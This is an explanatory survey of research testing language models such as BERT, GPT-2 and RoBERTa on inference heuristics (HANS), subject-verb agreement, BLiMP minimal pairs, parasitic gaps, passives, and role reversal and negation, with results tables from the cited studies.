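After training with 405 added pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, BERT got every swap item right, and its MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. Its accuracy also rose on relative clauses and prepositional phrases, which the added pairs did not target. Adding randomly shuffled sentences with random labels did not improve accuracy, so the structure of the added pairs mattered.

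Part of the gain came from BERT answering "entailment" less often, as its 19-point loss on the entailed overlap items shows. But BERT also got better at telling entailed items from non-entailed ones. With no added pairs, it answered "entailment" on 96% of the entailed overlap items and 72% of the non-entailed ones, a difference of 24 points. With 1,215 added pairs, it did so on 77% and 27%, a difference of 50 points.

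Passives showed no such improvement. With 1,215 pairs, BERT answered "entailment" on 67% of the entailed passives, down from 100%, and on 87% of the non-entailed ones. Adding passive sentences instead of swaps did not help either; accuracy on the non-entailed passives was 1%. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT may lack a usable representation of the passive and would need many more examples to learn what it implies. The transfer to other overlap items supports their missing-connection explanation, but only for some constructions. The subsequence and constituent items improved little.

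### Differences between runs of the same training

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs all started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label and in the order of the training examples.

On MNLI, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They all got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 items right and the same 526 wrong. But on the non-entailed overlap items in HANS, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points.

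| Non-entailed overlap items | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrases | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clauses | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunctions | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passives | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The original HANS experiment therefore used a fairly weak run of BERT, which scored 16% on these items and 0% on swaps. But even the best run was close to chance on these items overall, and no run scored above 14% on the subsequence items or 24% on the constituent items, so the failure was not bad luck. However, if a method raises the overlap score from 28% to 40% in a single run, the gain may only reflect variation between runs.

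McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many solutions that fit MNLI about equally well, so small random differences determine which one a run reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues examined this idea using the same 100 models in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022). They treated each model's parameters as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Each point has a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the labels, and training moves the model towards lower loss.

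To see whether two models had ended up in the same low region, or basin, Juneja and colleagues mixed their parameters in different proportions and measured the loss of each mixture on ordinary MNLI items. If the parameters of the models are θ_A and θ_B, and *L* is the loss, the height of the barrier between them is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

*L*(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − [α*L*(θ_A) + (1 − α)*L*(θ_B)]

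If both models have a loss of 0.5 and an equal mixture of the two has a loss of 0.7, the barrier is at least 0.2. Two models in the same basin have almost no barrier between them.

Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that did best on the non-entailed overlap items with the five that did worst. Barriers were low within each group and high between the groups. They also sorted all the models into two clusters by a related measure, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models. These clusters also predicted accuracy on the overlap items. The measure uses only MNLI items, yet it can detect a difference in strategy that MNLI accuracy barely shows.

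The models that did better on overlap items tended to do worse on constituent items than the models in the other cluster, so they had not simply learned the correct rule. Juneja and colleagues infer that the other cluster treats sentences more like unordered sets of words, while these models take account of phrases and clauses but often predict that the sentence entails them. Training can thus replace the broad overlap heuristic with the narrower constituent heuristic.

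Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for where in the network the models differ. They took the ten BERT runs that did best on the overlap items and the ten that did worst, joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, and measured the combined model's accuracy on MNLI. Joining early in the network barely lowered accuracy for any pair. Joining after about three quarters of the layers lowered it sharply if the models came from different groups but hardly at all if they came from the same group. This supports the view that all the runs extracted much the same information and differed in how they used it to choose a label.

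### Removing the rare counterexamples from MNLI

The experiments with added examples do not show whether the few counterexamples already in MNLI had any effect. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, removed the non-entailed MNLI pairs with the highest share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, then retrained several models. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more pairs, but removing the same number of random examples made little difference. At the largest removal, 6.4%, most of the pretrained models were close to chance.

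Tu and colleagues count 727 non-entailed pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, while the HANS paper counts 261. The two descriptions are nearly identical, so the gap may come from how each group matched words. For example, the count depends on whether a program ignores capital letters and punctuation, and on whether a word repeated in the hypothesis must also occur twice in the premise. By either count, these pairs make up less than 0.2% of MNLI. If the 6.4% refers to the whole training set, the removal experiment took out about 25,000 pairs, most of which had only partial overlap. The experiment therefore shows that high-overlap counterexamples matter as a group, but not how much the few hundred with complete overlap contribute.

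Models needed pretraining to benefit from these examples. BERT trained from random starting weights on all of MNLI, including the same counterexamples, scored 49.9% on HANS. Pretrained BERT scored 62.5% in the same study, higher than in earlier work, probably because Tu and colleagues trained for up to 20 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of the usual three or four. Accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three epochs, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The model also took longer to learn the high-overlap counterexamples in the training set than the average example.

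HANS is also unusually easy to learn from examples. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 HANS items, accuracy quickly reached 100%. With as many items from PAWS, a test of whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases, the models had difficulty reaching 90%. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS. A small number of counterexamples may be enough for HANS but not for more varied sentences.

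### Larger models and longer training

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) compared models after one and six epochs of MNLI training. They included RoBERTa, which has essentially the same design as BERT but was trained on about ten times as much text. The models come in base and large versions, which for BERT have 110 million and 340 million parameters. The table gives the median of six runs on MNLI and on the overlap items in HANS.

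| Model | Epochs | MNLI | Overlap, entailed | Overlap, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

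RoBERTa-large got most of the non-entailed overlap items right without added examples or a special training method. Its accuracy on them after six epochs was 49 points higher than BERT-base's, while its MNLI score was only about five points higher.

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the heuristic by subtracting accuracy on the non-entailed items from accuracy on the entailed ones. With longer training, BERT-base's gap fell from 93.7 points to 18.5. But after six epochs it answered "entailment" on about 62% of the entailed items and 57% of the others, so it had mostly stopped favoring one answer but could still hardly tell the two kinds of item apart. RoBERTa-large distinguished them well, with corresponding figures of 99.6% and 7.6%.

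Bandel and colleagues found that longer training helped less when the task was recognizing paraphrases. RoBERTa-large correctly classified 19.0% of the non-paraphrases in PAWS after one epoch and only 23.9% after six. Another result from Juneja and colleagues, which seems to conflict with the benefit of longer training, also comes from models trained on this task. Some of those models moved deeper into their basin with more training instead of escaping the heuristic.

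To explain the effect of size, Bandel and colleagues compared how well base and large pretrained models predict probable and improbable sentences. They measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual words higher probabilities. The large models had 4% to 8% lower perplexity than the base models on probable sentences, but 15% to 33% lower on improbable ones. Larger models may therefore be better at learning from rare cases, including the few MNLI pairs that contradict the heuristic. This is only a correlation, because the experiment did not change how well a model handled rare sentences and measure the effect on HANS.

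### What debiasing methods achieve

Debiasing methods change how a model learns from the existing data. One method, product of experts, trains the main model together with a simple model that sees only the suspected shortcuts. Training combines the two models' predictions, so the main model gains little by learning what the shortcuts already predict. Only the main model is used at test time.

*UNMASK* describes an automated way to find the shortcuts. A language model proposes surface patterns, statistical tests select those associated with a label, and another step edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the meaning relation between their sentences. If the edits lower the probability of the associated label, the classifier was using the pattern. The method confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, including word overlap.

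The best debiasing method in the study was a version of product of experts that also gives more weight to rare combinations of label and pattern. It raised BERT's overall HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% (averaged over three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points) and lowered its MNLI accuracy by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa-base started at 74.5% on HANS and gained 4.1 points. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa therefore improved HANS accuracy more than debiasing BERT did.

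BERT's 65.0% is also no higher than the overall scores of four debiasing methods from 2019, which Min and colleagues list as 66% to 74%. The second best of these scored 69% overall. It got 77% of the non-entailed overlap items right but only 68% of the entailed ones, on which ordinary BERT got 96%. Differences in training and between runs make close comparisons unreliable, but the heuristic clearly remains a problem for BERT under standard fine-tuning. In 2025, *When Does Meaning Backfire?* reported that BERT averaged 52% accuracy over ten new runs and answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS items. These figures imply about 97% accuracy on the entailed items and 7% on the rest.

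### HANS as a prompt

Researchers can test general-purpose models on HANS without fine-tuning them on MNLI. Madaan and colleagues tested six base models, which were pretrained but not instruction-tuned: Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three models from Mistral. Each prompt listed the possible answers as lettered choices, and the researchers took the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer.

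Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on HANS. One example improved the results considerably, and the gains levelled off after about ten examples. The models showed the same pattern on SNLI and MNLI, where the overlap heuristic usually works, so much of the initial difficulty probably came from the question format rather than the heuristic. Examples in a prompt do not change a model's parameters, so the models could already do more than their scores without examples suggested.

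Scale also mattered for the two models that Madaan and colleagues trained on 2 trillion tokens. With four examples in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model did not rise above chance on HANS. They found almost no HANS items in the training text, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain good scores by models trained on it. But they report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the remaining errors fall mainly on items where the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

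The same problem affects the result for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, it scored 82% on HANS, both with no examples in the prompt and with five. That score could mean 82% on each half, or 100% on the entailed items and 64% on the non-entailed items.

In a further experiment in that study, the researchers added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 87%, and it answered "no" on 1,759 more items. Across 30,000 items, this means it made roughly 1,600 fewer false "entailment" judgments and slightly more errors of the opposite kind. At least that many of its original 5,400 or so errors were therefore the kind the heuristic predicts, but whether most of them were cannot be determined from these figures. The diagrams also reduced its MNLI accuracy from 91% to 75%, because they made sentences with the same meaning look different,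 so the higher HANS score was not a sign of better inference in general. GPT-4o's score is also not a guide to how the models of late 2026 would do.

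## Subject-verb agreement and other minimal pairs

The evidence that BERT represented more sentence structure than it used on HANS came from tests of subject-verb agreement. Researchers first developed these tests for recurrent networks, which made very few errors on ordinary sentences but many more on sentences chosen or written to be hard.

### Errors on ordinary and difficult sentences

An English present-tense verb agrees with the main noun of its subject. In "The key to the cabinets is on the table," that noun is *key*, so the verb is singular, even though the plural *cabinets* comes right before it. Linguists call a noun that comes between the main noun and the verb and differs from the main noun in number an attractor, because it sometimes leads people to use the wrong verb form. A program that always matched the verb to the nearest preceding noun would get most sentences right but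 would incorrectly choose *are* in this one.

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with present-tense verbs. They trained a small LSTM (long short-term memory network, a type of recurrent network) on 9% of these sentences to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural from the words before it. The LSTM was wrong on only 0.83% of the test sentences. But a network that received only the common nouns before the verb was wrong on just 4.2%, so most ordinary sentences are a weak test of whether a network can find the subject.

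The LSTM's error rate depended heavily on the last noun between the subject and the verb.

| Last noun between subject and verb | Errors, singular subject | Errors, plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Same number as the subject | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Attractor | 6.5% | 5.4% |

The network given only the nouns was wrong on 46.4% of the sentences with attractors, so the full network must have used the other words to determine how the nouns were related. The full network's error rate rose to 17.6% on sentences with four attractors.

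Linzen and colleagues also tested language models trained only to predict the next word, by comparing the probabilities of the singular and plural verb forms. Their own small model was wrong on 6.78% of all test sentences and did worse than guessing on the hardest ones. A Google model with about a billion parameters was wrong on 28.5% of sampled sentences with one attractor. The researchers concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn agreement and that networks needed direct training on it.

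Two later studies contradicted this conclusion. *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues, 2018) found that LSTM language models do learn agreement on the same test if they have enough capacity. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) reported far better results than the Google model's, using a network with 650 units per layer compared with Google's 8,192. Capacity therefore cannot be the only factor, and Gulordava and colleagues point to careful tuning of the training settings.

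### Agreement in meaningless sentences

A network can also choose the right verb form from the meaning of the words rather than the grammar. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark," it might prefer *bark* because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. Gulordava and colleagues removed such clues by replacing every content word with a random word of the same grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds." Their test sentences, in four languages, had at least three words between the two words that agree.

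The LSTM language models' accuracy fell from 81.0% to 74.1% in English and from 92.1% to 85.5% in Italian, but stayed well above chance. The accuracy of Italian speakers, who chose between the same two word forms, fell by a similar amount, from 94.5% to 88.4%. Gulordava and colleagues tentatively concluded that the networks had formed abstract representations of grammar.

The English average combines two opposite changes. The test had only 41 original sentences, of two types. In one type, an embedded clause separates the verb from its subject. This type most directly requires finding the subject, and accuracy on it fell from 89.6% to 68.7% without help from meaning. In the other type, which has pairs of conjoined verbs such as *presents* and *states*, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 82.5%, apparently because some of the originals were ambiguous. For example, *needs* could be a noun after "if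 you have any questions or."

*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that other researchers suspected the networks of using a simple rule, such as giving every verb the number of the first noun in the sentence.

### Agreement in template sentences

Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, generated about 350,000 minimal pairs from templates. Some of these can test whether a model just matches the verb to the first noun. In "The bankers knew the officer smiles," the first noun is plural, but *smiles* agrees with the singular *officer*. Marvin and Linzen trained an LSTM on Wikipedia text with Gulordava and colleagues' settings, and it gave the correct verb a higher probability in 99% of pairs of this type, so it was not just matching the first noun. It did much worse when other words separated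 the verb from its subject.

| Construction | Example | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The author **laughs** | 94% | 96% |
| Clause under a verb | The bankers knew the officer **smiles** | 99% | 93% |
| Distant conjoined verb | The manager writes in a journal every day and **likes** to watch television | 61% | 82% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents **smiles** | 57% | 85% |
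| Across a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater **smile** | 56% | 88% |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love **swims** | 50% | 85% |
| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents **love** swims | 84% | 78% |

The 50% score isn't the result of guessing. Marvin and Linzen also list accuracy for each combination of singular and plural nouns, which we can use to calculate how often the LSTM and the human participants preferred a singular main verb.

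| Sentence opening | Correct verb | LSTM chose singular | People chose singular |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author that the minister likes | singular | 83% | 96% |
| The author that the ministers like | singular | 51% | 90% |
| The authors that the minister likes | plural | 82% | 23% |
| The authors that the ministers like | plural | 50% | 20% |

Whether the subject was singular or plural made almost no difference to the LSTM's choice of verb form. That choice depended on the noun inside the relative clause and on a general preference for singular verbs. People's choices depended mainly on the subject.

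The LSTM's accuracy also varied by verb. In the simple sentences, it was 100% for *is* and *are* but 60% for *swims*, so results can depend on which verbs researchers put in a template. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) therefore proposes two scores. One weights all verbs equally, to measure how systematically a model applies the rule. The other measures how much probability the model gives to correct verb forms in a context, which reflects what it is likely to write. A model that errs only on verbs it would rarely produce does well on the second score and worse on the first.

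Some of Marvin and Linzen's pairs did not isolate grammar. *Ever* normally needs a negative context, so "No students have ever lived here" is acceptable and "Most students have ever lived here" is not. A model based only on counts of short word sequences chose the wrong sentence in 94% of these pairs, presumably because "most students" is more common than "no students." The LSTM chose the right sentence in 40% of them, which is weak evidence of whether it had learned the rule for *ever*.

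Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and virtually all modern language models, did much better than LSTMs on the same tests. Millière reports that in Goldberg's tests, BERT was nearly perfect on the Wikipedia sentences, even with several attractors, and close to or above human level on the template sentences. But in a 2022 study by Lee and Schuster, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, scored at chance on certain sentences with reflexive pronouns such as *himself*, because it matched the pronoun to the nearest noun.

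### BLiMP and what its average hides

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, extended the method to a much wider range of English grammar. Their benchmark has 67 paradigms, each a set of 1,000 minimal pairs from one template. For each pair, a model gets credit if it gives the whole acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one:

*P*("No boy knew fewer than six guys") > *P*("No boy knew at most six guys")

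A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, however small the difference, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The two sentences have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. Comparing probabilities avoids asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical, which would also test whether it understands the question.

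Individual raters chose the intended answer 88.6% of the time, and the majority vote of 20 raters matched it 96.4% of the time. GPT-2 scored 81.5% overall. It came close to individual raters on subject-verb agreement (89.0% against 90.9%) but not on islands (70.6% against 84.9%). Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of. For example, "Which bikes is John fixing?" is acceptable, but "Which is John fixing bikes?" is not.

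*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP because its templates often produce sentences with implausible meanings and little variety in structure. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that some sentences are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers," but point out that both members of a pair are equally implausible. This answers the first criticism well but does not address the second, since a model could do well on 1,000 similar sentences and fail to apply the same rule in a different structure.

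Each paradigm contributes about 1.5 percentage points to the overall score, so a model could get every pair in one paradigm wrong and still score 98.5%.

### Adding targeted text during pretraining

In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (April 2026), Renduchintala and Bhatia examined scores on individual paradigms as well as the average. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 100 million tokens of web text. It scored 74.8% overall but below 50% on nine paradigms. Those nine averaged 35%, so the other 58 averaged 81%.

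To find out whether the model lacked examples or the ability to learn from them, they retrained it for each of the nine paradigms, replacing 1% of the text with documents that a larger language model wrote in various genres. These documents included about 3,000 sentences that used the target construction. As a control, they trained a model on text that included 1% synthetic text that did not target any construction.

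| Paradigm | Original text | 1% untargeted text | 1% targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ever* in the scope of *only* | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% |
| Quantifiers with *there is* | 23.4% | 12.6% | 51.8% |
| *What* or *that* before a distant gap | 23.8% | 24.6% | 41.2% |
| *Ever* in questions | 30.8% | 25.2% | 44.2% |
| Reflexive pronoun moved to the front | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% |
| Question word moved out of a subject clause | 40.4% | 31.3% | 52.2% |
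| Question word separated from its noun | 45.3% | 44.6% | 63.2% |
| The same, with two conjoined clauses | 46.5% | 40.7% | 62.4% |
| Reflexive pronoun after a relative clause | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% |

Eight of the nine paradigms improved. Four reached between 62% and 79%, two ended at about 52%, which guessing could easily produce on 1,000 pairs, and two stayed below 50%. The ninth did not improve. It has sentences like "The teachers who praised Maria blamed themselves," where the pronoun has to match *teachers* even though *Maria* is closer. Renduchintala and Bhatia suspect that the long distance and the nearby noun make this construction difficult, much as attractors do in agreement.

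For the four paradigms with clear recoveries, the same kind of network learned the distinction once it had more examples, so its design had not caused the earlier failures. In one case, only about 30 sentences with a fronted reflexive pronoun raised accuracy from 37.2% to 72.3%. The failure on the ninth paradigm does not prove that the network cannot learn it, because Renduchintala and Bhatia did not try more than 1% of targeted text or a larger model.

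They conclude that a lack of data was the main cause of eight of the nine failures. But a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the results of larger models. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 84.2% on BLiMP overall but only 49.6% on fronted reflexives, after training on more than 15 trillion tokens. That is 150,000 times as much text as the small model had. Even if the construction were a thousand times rarer in that text than in the experiment with 30 sentences, the text would have contained it about 4,500 times. The proportion of examples may matter more than their number.

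The added sentences also had the same structure as the test sentences, as in the experiments that added HANS-like examples to MNLI. Some of the improvement may be specific to that structure, although adding text for one paradigm often helped with related ones too. No BLiMP results exist for the models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether they still have trouble with these paradigms.

### Parasitic gaps and the argument for innate knowledge

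Some linguists use model failures as evidence about people. According to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, people know more about their language than they could have learned from what they heard as children, so some of that knowledge must be innate. If a language model, which has no built-in grammar, learns a construction from text alone, that suggests the construction can be learned without innate knowledge. If a model fails despite training on far more words than a child hears, supporters of the argument count the failure as evidence for it.

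The second case, from Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), uses a rare construction called a parasitic gap. A gap is a place where a phrase is missing because a word such as *who* stands for it earlier in the sentence. "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon" has one gap after *about* and another after *amuse*. The gap after *about* is acceptable only because of the other one, so the sentence becomes ungrammatical when *Anna* fills the second gap, as in "I know who the story about is likely to amuse Anna soon."

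One of their items compares "I know who John's talking to is about to annoy soon" with a version that has *you* after *annoy*. The version with *you* is ungrammatical, so *soon* should have a lower surprisal than *you* at that point. GPT-2 met this criterion on 5.6% of the 8,064 items. However, *you* might be a likely word after *annoy* whatever comes before. A second criterion corrects for this with control sentences that begin "I know that John's talking to Mary," where the object is required:

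Δ = surprisal(*you*) − surprisal(*soon*)

difference in differences = Δ(with *who*) − Δ(with *that*)

Suppose *you* has a surprisal of 3 bits and *soon* 10 bits in the sentence with *who*, and 2 and 12 bits in the control with *that*. Then Δ is −7 with *who* and −10 with *that*. The item fails the first criterion because −7 is negative, but passes the second because Δ is 3 bits higher with *who* than with *that*. GPT-2 passed the second criterion on 68.8% of the items.

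In *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025) replied that flaws in the sentences had lowered these scores. "John's talking to" can mean "John is talking to," which changes the structure of the sentence. Other items have complicated subjects, such as "Bob's decision to dance with." The researchers first removed the items with the ambiguous phrase. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to build new items with simpler subjects, such as "the story about," and checked the results by hand.

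| Items | Number | Passed the first criterion | Passed the second criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,064 | 5.6% | 68.8% |
| Without the ambiguous phrase | 5,760 | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| Rebuilt | 10 | 60% | 80% |

The filtered set is large enough to show that the ambiguity lowered the scores, but only by a few points. The larger gains come from just ten items, of which GPT-2 passed six by one criterion and eight by the other. Eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%, so it does not establish an improvement over 68.8%. The jump on the first criterion may simply be due to the new items using names such as *Anna* where the example above has *you*, since a specific name is usually much less probable than a common pronoun.

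Pistotti and colleagues call their findings preliminary and do not claim to have refuted the broader argument for innate knowledge. But their objection does weaken the inference from GPT-2's 5.6% score that the construction can't be learned from text. Even with perfect test sentences, GPT-2's failure would show only that one kind of learner had missed the pattern. The experiment with targeted text does not settle the dispute either. It shows that a network can learn some rare constructions when someone adds examples, but the poverty of the stimulus argument concerns learners who do not get those examples.

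### Verbs that resist the passive

Models do better on another problem that linguists have considered hard to learn, which is knowing which verbs can't be used in the passive. Most English verbs that take an object can be, but some cannot. Speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but reject "One hour was lasted by the meeting." They can't be rejecting the second sentence just because they have never heard it, since they accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer," which most of them have probably never heard either. The exceptions also differ between languages, so people must learn at least some of them.

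In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2026) had people rate 140 pairs of active and passive sentences with 28 verbs, on a scale from 0 to 100. Passives scored lower than actives by an average of 61.9 points for *last*, *take* and *require*, and 8.9 points for ordinary action verbs such as *push*. The difference was only 8.4 points for *emit*, *discharge* and similar verbs, which linguists had listed as exceptions.

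They then trained five GPT-2-style models on 100 million words, roughly what an English speaker hears by adolescence, and measured the same drop in log probability. Across verbs, the models' drops correlated with people's at 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. A model that used only sequences of up to three words reached 0.68. For individual sentence pairs, the language models' correlation was 0.65 out of a possible 0.93 or so, given how consistent the human ratings were.

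The match was much weaker on Ambridge and colleagues' older ratings of 475 verbs, where the correlation across verbs was 0.42. The lower consistency of those ratings explains only part of the difference. The ordinary verbs in Leong and Linzen's own test were fairly common and probably appeared in the passive many times in the training text, so the test does not show whether the models would accept the passive of a rare verb like *defenestrate*.

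To find out what the models had learned from, Leong and Linzen changed the training text. *Last* occurred about 181 times as often in the active as in the passive, and *drop* only about three times as often. They deleted all but 18 of the 1,146 passive sentences with *drop*, so that its ratio matched that of *last*. The retrained models gave passives with *drop* lower scores relative to the active, but not nearly as low as those with *last*. The same happened with most of the 12 pairs of verbs they tried. In further experiments, meaning had a separate effect. The passive was more acceptable for verbs that describe an event that changes the object. Dropping a cup changes the cup, for example, but a meeting that lasts an hour doesn't change the hour.

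## Role reversal and negation in sentences from brain-response experiments

Most minimal pairs test whether a model can recognize a grammatical sentence. A model could do well on them without tracking who did what to whom or whether a statement is true. To test these abilities, several researchers have used sentences from experiments on how the human brain responds to words.

### Why the sentences are useful

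Psycholinguists measure people's expectations about a word in two main ways. One is the cloze task, in which people fill in the missing word of an incomplete sentence without time pressure. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who choose it. The other measure is the N400, an electrical brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is usually stronger when the word fits the context poorly.

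Cloze answers and the N400 usually agree, but Ettinger (2020), in *What BERT Is Not*, chose three experiments in which they did not. One used the sentence opening "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had". *Served* is a good completion, but not when *customer* and *waitress* are swapped. People's cloze answers reflect the change, while their N400 response to *served* is about the same for both orders. This early response seems to depend on which nouns have appeared rather than on their roles. A model that predicts words by association should also fail to distinguish the two orders, so the sentences can show whether a model uses more of the context than word associations.

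Ettinger made three test sets from these experiments:

- **CPRAG-102** has 34 two-sentence contexts with three completions each. In one, a man can't get red color off his face after a kiss and asks the woman to stop wearing "that". The expected word is *lipstick*, and the wrong ones are *mascara*, which is also makeup, and *bracelet*.
- **ROLE-88** has 44 pairs of sentences with reversed roles, like the restaurant example.
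- **NEG-136** has 72 simple items, such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree" with their false counterparts, and 64 items from a later study that compared natural and less natural statements.

### BERT's results on roles and negation

Ettinger tested BERT before fine-tuning, by hiding the last word of each sentence and recording the probabilities that BERT gave to possible words. The main score was the share of comparisons in which the good completion had the higher probability. For role reversal, Ettinger compared the probability of the same verb in the two contexts. A stricter score counted only differences greater than 0.01.

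| Comparison | Number | BERT-base | BERT-large | BERT-large, difference over 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected noun above both wrong nouns | 34 | 73.5% | 79.4% | 58.8% |
| Verb more probable with the right roles | 44 | 75.0% | 86.4% | 43.2% |
| True noun above false noun, affirmative | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True noun above false noun, negative | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

BERT was clearly sensitive to role reversal, but the effect was often small. People's cloze probabilities differed by 0.233 on average between the right and the reversed roles, while BERT-large's probabilities differed by at least 0.01 in fewer than half of the pairs.

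BERT-large gave *served* a probability 0.6 lower when the customer was the one acting, but *served* was still its top choice for what the customer did to the waitress. Because the reversal did lower the probability, Ettinger attributed the errors to weak knowledge of events and roles rather than to insensitivity to word order.

This result supports the view that BERT failed on the subject-object swaps in HANS because fine-tuning had not taught it to use information it already had. But the role-reversal sentences may be easier, because in Ettinger's examples the last noun before the verb always refers to the person acting. A model could therefore do well by linking each verb to the nearest noun.

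BERT gave *bird* a higher probability than *tree* after "A robin is not a", and it made the corresponding choice for all 18 nouns, so its 0% on negative sentences was not the result of guessing. On natural negative statements, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very", BERT-large gave the true completion a higher probability in all eight cases. On the eight less natural ones, including one about whether vitamins and proteins are not very *good* or not very *bad*, it scored 0% again. In the preprint, Ettinger (2019) suggested that the natural statements were probably more frequent in BERT's training text.

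Another reason for caution about the 0% is that hardly anyone would write "A robin is not a tree", so a program that predicts text would probably give *tree* a low probability even if it processed *not* correctly. People's N400 responses also favored the false completion in these sentences. The test shows that BERT's probabilities did not follow truth, but it does not show that BERT had learned nothing about negation.

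### Role reversal with tighter controls

Some tests of role reversal pair a person with an object. A model can reject "The laptop bought the teacher" because laptops don't buy things, without working out the structure of the sentence. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) avoids this problem by using materials from two brain-response experiments. It tests seven models (three sizes of GPT-2, two of BERT and two of RoBERTa) on three kinds of minimal pair.

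| Change | Pairs | Plausible | Implausible | Early human response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the nouns | 120 | which customer the waitress served | which waitress the customer served | Little difference |
| Change the verb form | 96 | The hearty meal was devoured | The hearty meal was devouring | Little difference |
| Replace a noun | 120 | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired | Clear difference |

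Lee and colleagues measured the effect of each change as the verb's surprisal in the implausible sentence minus its surprisal in the plausible one. The effect was smaller for swapped nouns than for replaced nouns, as in people's early responses, and the smallest GPT-2 model was not sensitive to the swaps. But in every model the effect was largest when the verb form changed, which makes little difference to people's early responses. They concluded that the models lacked the single general process that people seem to use to handle roles.

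The verb-form result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it compares two forms of a verb in the same context, while the other two kinds of pair compare the same verb in different contexts. The effect therefore also includes any general tendency to expect *devoured* rather than *devouring* after *was*.

For four of the models, Lee and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representation of the verb to decide whether the verb was plausible in its sentence. This method, called probing, can find information that does not show up in a model's predictions. For swapped nouns, accuracy stayed near chance in the smallest GPT-2, reached about 70% in the medium GPT-2 and the large BERT, and peaked at about 90% in the large RoBERTa. It then fell to about 70% in RoBERTa's final layers, so some of the information may have been lost before the model made its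 prediction.

Lee and colleagues also examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each word's representation draws on other words. In the smallest GPT-2, one head gave 53% of the verb's attention to its subject and 18% to its object, whether or not the roles made sense. They inferred that the model could tell the roles apart but made poor use of them when predicting the verb. But they had picked this head because it gave the most attention to the subject. In their examples the subject is also the nearest noun, so a head that attends to the nearest noun would produce the same figures.

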